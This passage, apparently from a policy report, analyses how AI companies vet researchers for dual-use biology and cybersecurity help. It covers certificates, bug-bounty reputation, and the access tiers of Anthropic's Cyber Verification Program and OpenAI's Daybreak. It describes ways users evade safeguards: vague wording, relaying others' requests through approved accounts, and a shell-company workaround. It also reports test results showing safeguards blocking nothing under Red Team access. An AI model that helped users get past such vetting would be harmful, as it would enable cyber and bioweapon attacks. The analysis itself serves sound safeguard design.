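Other forms of concealment are somewhat more suspicious. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions in quarterly progress reports deliberately vague, which had nothing to do with getting past a regional block. The chikungunya researchers described their changes to the virus by emphasising the functions it lost rather than those it gained. Both could be innocent, since scientists may hide details from rivals or choose words that will not frighten a funder. The published evidence seems to favour Koblentz's position. Weber may turn out to be right about some of the institutions, but nothing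 Anthropic has released shows it.

Koblentz said he would want to know more about each researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and whether the country has an active weapons programme. An AI company can look up much of this, but identifying weapons programmes is mostly a matter for intelligence agencies.

### When the state runs the laboratory

An affiliation check works well against an outsider such as Harris, who had no laboratory backing him. It is less effective against an insider, though an honest employer can still monitor its staff and would want to stop an attack. If a government has ordered weapons research at a state laboratory, the check fails because the director will truthfully confirm that the scientist works there and that the project is approved. The only good remedy under Feldman and colleagues' vouching scheme is to leave the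 laboratory off its list.

Interviewing the scientist might not help either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. A junior scientist there could honestly have signed a statement that the work was peaceful.

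The remaining option is to judge users by their institution or country. Weber wants companies to limit the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers and to deny them to scientists from Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are still developing prohibited weapons. This is probably a reasonable precaution for the strongest models, but it would exclude many honest virologists. A ban on military institutes would be simpler but no more accurate, since it would also exclude Fort Detrick's vaccine researchers.

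Leaving such decisions to a company alone is also uncomfortable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that AI companies are making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but noted, as Gounder reports, that its efforts were voluntary.

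Companies and governments each have part of the information they need. Anthropic can read what researchers tell Claude, including things they would never publish, while intelligence agencies may know who runs an institute and why. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities. For vetting, it would be more useful for officials in Anthropic's life-science partnership to tell the company which laboratories they distrust, if they were willing.

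## What certificates, employers and bug reports show about a security researcher

In most countries, anyone can work as a security researcher without a licence. The field has nothing like a biosafety committee, and many capable researchers have no employer to vouch for them. An AI company that wants to vet one has to rely on exam certificates, accreditation schemes, letters from employers and clients, and public lists of the flaws a person has reported. The industry created most of these records to help clients find competent testers, so they are better evidence of skill, which attackers also have, than of good intentions.

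### Exams in breaking into computers

One of the best-known certificates is the OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional), from the training company OffSec. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines on a simulated network. They score points for getting into a machine and for taking full control of it, and they need 70 out of 100 to pass. They then have another day to write a report, which must be detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack.

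A proctor supervises the OSCP+ exam, but OffSec sets no prerequisites, so candidates don't need a job, a reference or a clean criminal record. According to OffSec's *OSCP+ Standalone Exam*, two attempts without the training course cost $1,699.

GIAC, another American body, issues the GIAC Penetration Tester certificate (GPEN). Its supervised exam lasts three hours and has 82 questions, including practical tasks on real lab machines. The exam tests whether candidates can attack stored passwords, control a computer they have taken over and keep their access to a company's network. Criminal hackers need much the same skills, but GIAC also binds everyone it certifies to a code of ethics and accepts complaints from the public.

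A false claim to hold an OSCP is easy to expose. Certificates issued since April 2022 carry a QR code that links to the holder's digital record, and OffSec answers requests about older ones. The reviewer still has to compare the name with the applicant's identity document. Cheating in the exam is harder to detect afterwards. OffSec's *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP* says that cheaters most often buy the answers from someone else. If OffSec catches them, it can revoke their certificate and ban them for life. It may also revoke the certificate of a person whose notes they used.

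An attacker who already has the skills can get an OSCP without cheating, for $1,699 and two days' work. The original OSCP never expires. OffSec introduced the OSCP+, which expires after three years, in November 2024, but a reviewer may still see a ten-year-old OSCP from someone who has since changed careers.

Many defenders have not taken these exams. A hospital's network administrator, for example, may never have trained as an attacker but still need AI help to find security holes in the hospital's systems.

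### Experience, a referee and an ethics code

The CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) is closer to a conventional professional qualification. It covers security broadly, including management and risk, and requires an exam and five years of relevant paid work. A degree or another certificate can replace one of those years.

A member of ISC2, the body that awards the certificate, must then attest that the candidate's account of their experience is true to the best of the member's knowledge. Candidates who know no members can ask ISC2 to endorse them instead, but must prove their employment. ISC2 also audits a random selection of applications, according to its *Apply for Certification*.

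ISC2 also requires candidates to disclose felony convictions, any involvement in computer crime, and any professional licence or certificate they have lost, and it may refuse someone who discloses any of these. However, candidates supply the answers themselves, and the investigations listed on ISC2's consent form cover employment, education and credentials but not criminal records. A candidate could therefore lie about a conviction. The question about convictions also misses criminals who have never been caught, because they can truthfully answer no.

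An impostor would therefore need to pass the exam and either find a careless member or produce plausible proof of a job. These requirements are a bigger obstacle than the OSCP's for an attacker with no employment history, but not for one who works in the industry. ISC2 can later revoke the certificate for a knowing breach of its ethics code, according to ANSI's *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional*. This gives people whose careers depend on a CISSP a reason to follow the code.

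An outsider can confirm a CISSP certificate with one click on its digital badge. But requiring one for access would admit many trustworthy people who manage security teams or write policies and never need an exploit, and it would exclude many people who write exploits for a living but have no CISSP.

### CREST and the British government's CHECK scheme

CREST, an international non-profit based in Britain, examines individual testers and accredits the firms they work for. It has accredited nearly 500 companies. An accredited firm has to meet requirements on its procedures, testing approach, data security, and staff vetting and development.

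A firm's CREST accreditation does not mean that a particular employee has passed a CREST exam. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* states that staff need no CREST qualification, because assessors can judge their skills and experience in other ways. CREST has begun asking everyone who delivers an accredited service to register, sign a code of conduct and get a CREST ID. If CREST would confirm these IDs to an AI company, an ID would be better evidence than a letter with the firm's logo.

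In August 2020 CREST learned that files about two of its exams were on Dropbox and GitHub. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that 25 of the files were a problem, and that CREST held NCC Group, a large security company, "vicariously responsible" for the employees involved. NCC Group (2021) replied that the investigation had found no evidence that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. The breaches dated from about 2012 to 2014, roughly six years before CREST learned of them. A reviewer at an AI company could not detect such a leak from a certificate.

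The UK's CHECK scheme has much stricter requirements. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs it for firms that test government systems and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council and at least SC clearance, a mid-level government clearance that involves background checks and vetting by the UK government's security services.

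CHECK is the closest counterpart in cybersecurity to the FBI's clearance for scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. To fake CHECK status, someone would have to deceive government vetters, or forge a clearance and rely on nobody calling to verify it. Firms must also send the NCSC their testers' reports on most systems, and the NCSC reviews a sample of them during the year.

An AI company may have trouble confirming a clearance. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells clients to check with the government's vetting service and to allow plenty of time because it is short of staff. An AI company in California isn't a client and might get no answer. The guide also warns that membership does not guarantee that a firm is free of security risk, since background checks reflect only the situation on the day they were done.

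CHECK leaves out nearly everyone outside its British member firms. Requiring an equivalent worldwide would exclude most people who look for flaws in open-source software.

### Letters from employers and clients

An honest applicant who has a job can easily get a letter from their employer. The letter can confirm that the applicant works as a tester and that the work involves attacking systems. As with a biosafety approval, someone has to verify the letter by phone.

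A reference letter from a security firm is less convincing than one from a university. A laboratory needs premises, equipment and usually a biosafety officer, but a security company can legitimately be one person with a laptop. When that person is the applicant, calling the company doesn't provide an independent check. A letter from a large, established employer is better evidence, because the firm is risking its reputation and probably knows whether the person should have access.

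A document from the client is more useful for judging purpose. Before a professional test, the client and the testers agree which systems the testers may attack and how. CHECK firms must hold a scoping meeting with the people responsible for the system's risks and technical staff who know the system. The resulting agreement is similar to a biologist's approved project, but it also shows that the target's owner has consented.

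But clients often want tests kept confidential, and an impostor can name an accomplice as the client. The agreement also covers only one test, and after granting access, the AI company often can't tell whether the code in a request belongs to that client. A researcher who studies open-source software at home has no client to provide a document.

### Credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists publicly known security flaws by number. Hundreds of organisations, many of them software makers, assign the numbers and write the entries. An entry can credit the person who found the flaw, but the credit is optional and may show only an online nickname.

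The catalogue is public, so a reviewer can find the entry in a minute. Confirming that the entry belongs to the applicant takes more care, because an impostor can claim a stranger's nickname. The reviewer could ask the applicant to post a code from an account under that nickname, or could contact the software maker that handled the report.

A credit shows that a flaw became public and that its finder was recognised for it. It is also evidence of responsible behaviour, because the finder has often told the software's maker first and waited for a fix. It doesn't prove this, since a person can publish a flaw without warning anyone and still receive a CVE number. A CVE number doesn't prove much skill either, because an impostor could find an easy flaw in an abandoned student project that nobody uses. The reviewer therefore has to look at which software was affected and not just count credits.

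Many defenders have no CVEs credited to them. Professional testers often sign confidentiality agreements, and a flaw in one company's private website usually gets no CVE number. Synack, a company that supplies vetted freelance testers, asks applicants to list only CVEs that outsiders can verify, but it also accepts certificates and work experience.

### How HackerOne keeps score

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, produce a more detailed record. HackerOne, a large bounty platform, gives every researcher 100 points at the start and changes the total as companies close the researcher's reports. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists these changes, among others:

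| What the company decided | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid flaw | +7 |
| Duplicate of a flaw someone else reported, before it became public | +2 |
| Informative, but not a flaw that needs fixing | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the company's average bounty. A researcher who finds severe flaws therefore gains points much faster than one who finds many minor ones.

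Researchers can also raise their total just by being more active, so HackerOne calculates two averages. Signal is the average number of points per report, excluding bounty points, and ranges from −10 to 7. For example, a researcher with three valid reports for every one that was not applicable has a signal of (3 × 7 − 5) ÷ 4, which is 4. Impact is the average number of points per bounty and ranges from 0 to 50. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* explains that each average needs more than three reports or bounties, and that duplicates don't count.

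These numbers help a company decide whose report to read first. They measure accuracy well, and an applicant can't just make them up. But the profiles are public, so an AI company would need to make applicants prove that they control the ones they claim. The numbers also measure only the quality of submitted reports, so a researcher who sends ten excellent reports and secretly sells an eleventh flaw to criminals keeps a perfect signal.

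### Vetted pools

Some HackerOne customers want more than a good score before they let an unfamiliar researcher test a sensitive system. HackerOne offers them HackerOne Clear, a pool of researchers who accept stricter rules and undergo further checks. One contractor compares each researcher's identity document with a photo taken live. Another searches the past seven years of criminal records, and HackerOne repeats that search regularly.

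Researchers qualify for the criminal check only after doing well on the platform. HackerOne's *Background Checks* sets minimums of 4 for signal, 15 for impact and $15,000 for total bounties. It also excludes people from places where such checks are illegal, including Hong Kong, Iran and Israel. Israel has a large security industry, so this rule excludes many professionals for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

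HackerOne displays a blue badge on the profiles of researchers who pass an identity check and a criminal check. The badge is one of the most useful records in the field for an AI company, because it combines these checks with a history of reporting flaws to the owners of the affected systems. The criminal check has the same limit as the FBI's.

Synack vets everyone who joins its pool of testers through a résumé review, a technical test, an interview, and an identity and background check. Applicants with an OSCP can skip the résumé review and the technical test, and those with a GPEN or a CREST tester's certificate can skip some of the assessment. None of these certificates exempts the holder from the background check. Synack doesn't treat passing an exam as evidence that a person is safe, even though it has a commercial interest in admitting good testers quickly.

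### Does proof of skill lower the risk?

Requiring a certificate in attacking computers could make an access programme more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the requirement cuts attackers from ten to five per 1,000 admitted users. If each of those five can do three times as much damage as the average attacker could before, expected damage rises by half.

A decent argument for skill tests is that they keep out the attackers who would benefit most from the model. AI companies care about the harm their models add, and a model may save an expert only an afternoon's work on an exploit that a beginner couldn't write alone.

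The argument was probably stronger when models were weaker. A model that can do days of skilled work also lets an expert attack many more targets at once, and an expert is better than a novice at noticing when the model's output is wrong. Which effect is larger depends on the model, and nobody seems to have measured it for admitted users. Until someone does, counting a skill certificate as a safety measure would be unwise.

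Proof of skill helps in vetting because it makes the applicant's story more plausible. Someone with an OSCP who asks for help with exploits probably works in the field. Anthropic accepts several of these records, presumably for that reason. But some established professionals with genuine certificates have become criminals.

A long record of responsible disclosure is better evidence. Someone who has spent five years reporting flaws to their owners has repeatedly turned down the chance to exploit them or sell them elsewhere. The record takes time to build, so an attacker in a hurry won't have one. Researchers can also lose this record, because HackerOne can remove those who break its rules. A full-time bounty hunter would then lose income as well as reputation.

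This is largely right, but an attacker with the necessary skills can earn bounties while building a cover story, so the record costs less than it appears to. A researcher can also report ordinary flaws and withhold the most valuable one. The threat of losing the record deters misuse only if the AI company links each account to the bounty profile and tells the platform about misuse. Otherwise, a researcher banned by the AI company would still have a clean public record.

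The greater harm from requiring a long public record falls on honest applicants. If 20% of honest applicants and 2% of malicious ones have such a record (again invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 0.1, far better than an exam is likely to achieve. But a company that required one would refuse four out of five honest applicants, including most newcomers and everyone whose work is confidential. It makes sense to accept a public record as one way to qualify, and to ask people without one for other evidence, such as a client's confirmation.

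### Countries that license testers

Singapore is unusual in licensing penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems). Since April 2022, firms and freelancers who sell it there have needed a licence under the country's Cybersecurity Act. The regulator considers whether the applicant, or a firm's senior officers, are "fit and proper", and counts convictions for fraud or dishonesty against them. Selling the service without a licence can lead to a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

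Ghana began licensing security firms in 2023 and also accredits individual professionals. Malaysia brought in licences for penetration-testing firms in 2024.

An AI company can check a Singaporean security firm's licence on the regulator's public list, which is quicker and safer than assessing the firm's website. The licence would be hard for a front company to fake, and losing it would hurt a real firm. It is weaker evidence about the individual user, though, because the regulator assesses a firm's officers and not every tester. A company's in-house security team doesn't need a licence.

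No study appears to have tested whether licensing has reduced misconduct in any of these countries. There is little reason to expect much effect on ordinary hackers, who aren't selling a service and already risk prison for breaking into systems without permission. Licensing is more likely to deter dishonest firms that want paying clients, but they are probably a small part of the problem.

### When AI earns the reputation

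In June 2025 XBOW, a start-up whose AI software looks for flaws with little human help, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, but the software had found the flaws.

HackerOne's scoring allows this because it rewards results, regardless of who or what produced them. HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard*, for instance, multiplies a researcher's reputation by their percentile ranks for signal and impact. XBOW was open about its methods, but a person with modest skills can now use similar tools to build a record that once took years, which makes vetting harder. They might even build that record with an AI company's public model, then use it to apply for access to the same company's restricted model.

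AI has made it very easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports used to identify real vulnerabilities, but less than 5% did in 2025.

Bad bug reports were common before chatbots. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* (2015) put the average share of valid reports on the platform at 19%, and at only 6% for some companies. AI has mostly increased the number of bad reports, and the people who read them are often volunteers.

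Node.js, an open-source project whose software runs many websites, received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. It then began requiring researchers to have a signal of at least 1.0, though new researchers can still send a limited number of reports. If all of a researcher's counted reports are either valid or not applicable, a signal of 1.0 means half are valid. That standard is modest, but it gives people a new reason to want a good score when AI is making one easier to get.

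Many of the extra reports probably describe real flaws. HackerOne reports a 76% rise in submissions and a 25-fold increase in unresolved critical flaws. If AI keeps finding serious flaws faster than people can fix them, long lists of valid reports will become common and therefore less informative about a researcher.

Supervised exams remain more reliable evidence of a person's own ability. OffSec bans ChatGPT and other chatbots from its OSCP exam, and a proctor watches candidates. But a person's own ability matters less when AI can supply the skills they lack. Someone who would fail the exam could still do a lot of damage with a strong model.

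AI can help an applicant write bug reports, but it can't give them a clean criminal record or a client who will answer a reference call. Companies that relied on bug reports because they were hard to produce should probably give more weight to criminal record checks and client references. They should probably also give more weight to how long an applicant has been reporting bugs, since five years of steady reporting that began before 2023 is still difficult to fake.

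### A plan for authorising researchers

The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers reserve dual-use help for authenticated researchers, and sketches how this could work. Its main example is help with proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Defenders use these exploits to decide which of many possible flaws to fix first, but criminals can build them into malware.

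Approved researchers would prove their identity when they sign up and authenticate again whenever they want to use the blocked features. They might also have to use multi-factor login and accept more detailed records of what they do. These measures mainly protect against stolen accounts.

The paper suggests finding researchers through bug bounty programmes and universities, and says the community could include tens of thousands of skilled people. It says HackerOne has more than a million registered users, most of whom are probably inactive or hobbyists. An account there would be a useless test on its own. A developer would need a threshold like the one for HackerOne Clear, and would have to decide what to do about people from the countries that Clear excludes.

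The paper also ranks defenders by maturity, meaning how well they can use powerful AI securely, and by how much society depends on their work. This is a sensible way to decide who would benefit most from early access, but like the certificates, it doesn't show whether a defender is honest.

Monitoring security testers will be awkward because their requests may contain a client's passwords, network plans or unfixed flaws, which the client would not want an AI company to store. According to the paper, a developer can learn something from login times and request volume without reading any content. Those clues might reveal a stolen account, but they would rarely distinguish an authorised attack from a criminal one, because both can involve the same amount of work at the same time of day.

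The paper also recommends that governments consider protecting developers who follow agreed safeguards from liability, and that they protect independent researchers who use the tools for security work. Without protection for developers, a cautious company might refuse access to anyone who doesn't work for a large employer, whatever their record.

For the most powerful models, the paper offers an alternative that avoids most of these credentials. The operator, perhaps a government, would keep the model to itself and use it to attack clients' systems at their request. The operator would have to confirm that the client owns the target, which is much easier than judging whether a stranger is honest. This would do little for independent researchers, because they usually look for flaws in other people's software.

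## Cybersecurity access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both unlock some defensive work for individual security researchers who prove their identity, but they reserve penetration testing for organisations. A bug-bounty hunter with years of good reports can therefore get less help from either company than a small testing firm that passes review. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the professional evidence it accepts from firms, while OpenAI publishes only general criteria. OpenAI requires individuals to protect their accounts with a physical security key.

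Anyone can use Anthropic's public models without approval for everyday secure programming, including reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting security alerts. However, those models' safeguards "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

### Project Glasswing and choice by invitation

Anthropic began by choosing which defenders got access. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. The partners included Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company wanted to give the partners time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic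 added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in early June.

Hand-picking well-known organisations probably lets in very few impostors, but it leaves out nearly every legitimate defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying favours well-connected applicants, who are not necessarily the most honest or the most in need.

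Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Repairs seem to have gone much more slowly. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* cites a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who studied a separate set of 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported. Only 2,736 of these had reached Anthropic's public ledger, where 202 were marked as fixed. Attackers can still use an unfixed flaw, so the benefit of admitting more defenders depends partly on whether anyone has time to fix what they find.

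Vetted partners could still lose access. On 12 June the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in response Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. Anthropic may have had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, since vetting a company doesn't reveal the nationality of each employee who logs in. By August it was offering Mythos 5 again.

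### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the original Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which was free and gave vetted users fewer blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single level of access. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes into a new CVP with three tiers. All three include recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, and Anthropic sets these rules for them:

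| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids and flight operating systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
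| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The applicant has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and list the work that Red Team Access would not allow. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access. Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access.

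Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference. Anthropic also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", but attackers can avoid this rule by not stating their intent.

Anthropic tested the first two tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. Todd reports that the safeguards on the public model blocked the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. The safeguards would therefore do little to stop an impostor in the Red Team tier on this kind of task, which makes the vetting for that tier much more important.

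### The evidence for Red Team Access

For Defense Access, an applicant completes an identity or business check, describes the work and accepts the terms. Red Team Access also requires professional evidence, which depends on the kind of applicant:

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to test them) | Proof that the organisation has a security programme; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and one sign of skill |
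| Testing firm with a recognised proof | One of these in the firm's own name: a recent CVE credit, the right to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), or an accreditation such as CREST or CHECK |
| Smaller testing firm without one | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; at least two testers with certificates in offensive security; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
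| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, but without proof of a security programme |

An in-house team can prove that its employer has a security programme by showing, for example, a current certificate for ISO 27001 (a standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. In-house and government teams can show their skill with members' certificates, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test.

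The weakest requirement is probably the CVE credit, because a firm with a recent one doesn't have to be a year old or name a client. A front company could meet the requirement by finding one easy bug. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer can still refuse such a firm. Asking every testing firm for a client reference would make the check harder to pass dishonestly and add little work for firms that have clients.

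Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification body's directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, because applicants write their own profiles and can edit screenshots. A firm's own website is acceptable for some facts, such as the services it offers. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its rules why individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. This is probably because the tier relies on things only an organisation can supply, such as a manager who approves each test or company computers that someone other than the tester controls. A freelancer may be honest, but has no colleagues who might notice misuse.

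### Seat limits and security controls

Red Team and Specialized Access limit how many people in an organisation can use them. The organisation may add only members of the team named in its application. On Claude Console, the service for developers, every administrator also counts toward the limit. If the organisation exceeds its limit there, all its users lose access until it is back under.

Limiting the number of users in each organisation leaves fewer accounts to steal. If each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), an organisation with 25 users would have about a 2.5% chance of losing at least one. The chance would be about 7% with 75 users and about 63% with 1,000. The limit does not stop a small criminal group with a registered company, because the whole group would fit within 25 seats.

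Organisations must also attest to their own security. Those with Red Team Access need staff background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant login, which a fake website can't intercept. The requirements for Defense Access are lighter, but will include phishing-resistant login from 15 December 2026. Anthropic can enforce a few of these rules through software. For instance, Claude Console keeps the extra access switched off until the customer's settings comply. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement for background checks.

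Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The company exempts some organisations and plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control.

### A small firm and a bug-bounty hunter apply

For example, the owner of a three-person testing firm might have a CVE credit from an earlier job. Because the credit is in the owner's name and not the firm's, the firm would have to apply as a smaller firm without a recognised proof. It would meet the listed requirements for evidence if it had been registered for 18 months, described its services on its website, had two testers with an OSCP and sent in a redacted test report from the spring.

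The security requirements may be harder to meet. Three people who work on their own laptops would need to give the firm control of those machines and arrange background checks on each other. They would also need an Enterprise or Console account, because Anthropic's Team plan allows only Defense Access.

Applicants who qualify for Defense Access receive it while Anthropic considers the rest of their application. The Red Team review should take two weeks, but Anthropic says high demand is slowing reviews. After approval, the firm may still use Claude only on its own systems, because CVP approval doesn't cover work for customers. To use Claude for customers, the firm must register its testing as a "managed service", explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who signs off. This review takes about another week. If the firm waits for each approval before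 applying for the next, it needs at least three weeks before Claude can help fully with a paying client's test.

Independent bug-bounty hunters have a quicker process. They apply as individuals from a paid account, pass the identity check and describe their work. Links to public bounty profiles can speed up the review, which should take two days. They don't need a second approval to look for flaws in other companies' products, because Anthropic counts independent bounty work as internal use as long as they follow the bounty scheme's rules.

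Defense Access lets the hunter analyse malware and check whether a suspected flaw is real. A company that runs a bounty may also want the hunter to demonstrate how far an intruder could get by combining several flaws. Building that demonstration is exploit development, which falls under Red Team Access, and an individual would not qualify for that tier even with five years of valid reports.

The hunter could apparently get around this by registering a one-person company and having the next CVE credit issued in its name. The company would then have one of the recognised proofs, though it would still have to attest to the security controls. This would not make the hunter any more trustworthy, and a dishonest hunter could do the same. A better rule would let individuals apply for exploit work on listed bounty targets if they have a long record and a recent criminal check, such as the one HackerOne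 arranges.

### OpenAI's path from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 as a pilot alongside its GPT‑5.3‑Codex model. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues against choosing defenders by hand, as Anthropic was then doing with Glasswing. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. This is fairer to people without connections, but OpenAI kept some manual selection. Willison (2026) noted that anyone who wanted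 its best security tools still had to fill in another application form.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access that existed by May. Ordinary GPT‑5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, wrote the exploit and ran it against a live target.

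On 10 August OpenAI renamed the levels Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also introduced GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a specialised model for the Red tier. In one example, this model explains how to read the login cookies saved in Chrome on a Mac without triggering the computer's permission prompt, while the Blue tier's model refuses. A penetration tester might need these instructions, but a thief could also use them to take over someone's accounts.

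By late November, which tier a user needed also depended on how new the model was, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra, GPT‑6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6.2 Sol, GPT‑6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
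| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | Only with separate approval |

The August announcement described Red as open to approved individuals, but OpenAI now accepts applications for it only from organisations. A few individuals may have access as exceptions. Other individual applicants get no extra help from OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic gives individuals more access. Those with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, its newest Mythos model, for defensive work.

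### How people and organisations apply to OpenAI

An individual seeking cybersecurity access from OpenAI first needs a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. OpenAI then checks their identity through the verification company Persona. The check covers a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants must be at least 18. Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval, and OpenAI may ask about their security work before it decides.

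OpenAI announced that individuals would need the physical key from 1 September 2026, but later gave existing users until 1 October. The key holds a passkey, a secret code that replaces the password and cannot leave the device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When a user registers the key, OpenAI checks signed information about which model of key it is, so the user can't pass off a software copy as a physical key.

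This protection can cause problems for honest users. OpenAI switches off logins by password, email and text message for these accounts. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot bypass these restrictions. The required security setting also isn't available on employer-managed accounts. A security engineer whose company hasn't applied for access would need to use a personal account, which the employer might not allow.

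Companies apply from inside OpenAI's products. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. One approval covers both the chat products and the API. Governments have their own form. OpenAI also uses its general form for organisations to ask whether the request supports a government's work, so a contractor must disclose any government connection.

OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion favours people who protect a lot of software, but doesn't test whether they are honest. OpenAI doesn't specify in its published rules which certificates or bug reports would satisfy it. Small firms and impostors can therefore both prepare more easily for Anthropic's review than for OpenAI's.

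### Traceable users and evidence about their work

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares CVP with the know-your-customer rules for banks, because it ties offensive research to a verified person and organisation. The comparison fits OpenAI's route for individuals even better, because a hardware key makes it more likely that the person named on the ID was the one using the account. This makes misuse easier to trace, but the key does not show whether that person is a penetration tester or a thief.

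Professional evidence fills part of that gap. A recent client reference, for example, shows that a firm does authorised testing. But such evidence doesn't help if a criminal steals an approved tester's account.

How much each check helps depends on how attackers get in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers would get into a programme each year, 60 with stolen accounts and 40 as impostors. Hardware keys that stop 90% of account thefts would leave 46 attackers. Requiring professional evidence that stops half the impostors would leave 80, and using both checks would leave 26. If 20 attackers used stolen accounts and 80 were impostors, the keys alone would leave 82 and the evidence alone 60. Neither company appears to have published how many attackers use each method. As keys become common, more attackers will probably try to pass the vetting themselves.

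A hardware key also doesn't stop an approved user from sharing access. The user can log in properly and then pass other people's requests through their own computer, as the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case did for its customers. OpenAI's terms forbid this, but only monitoring would reveal it.

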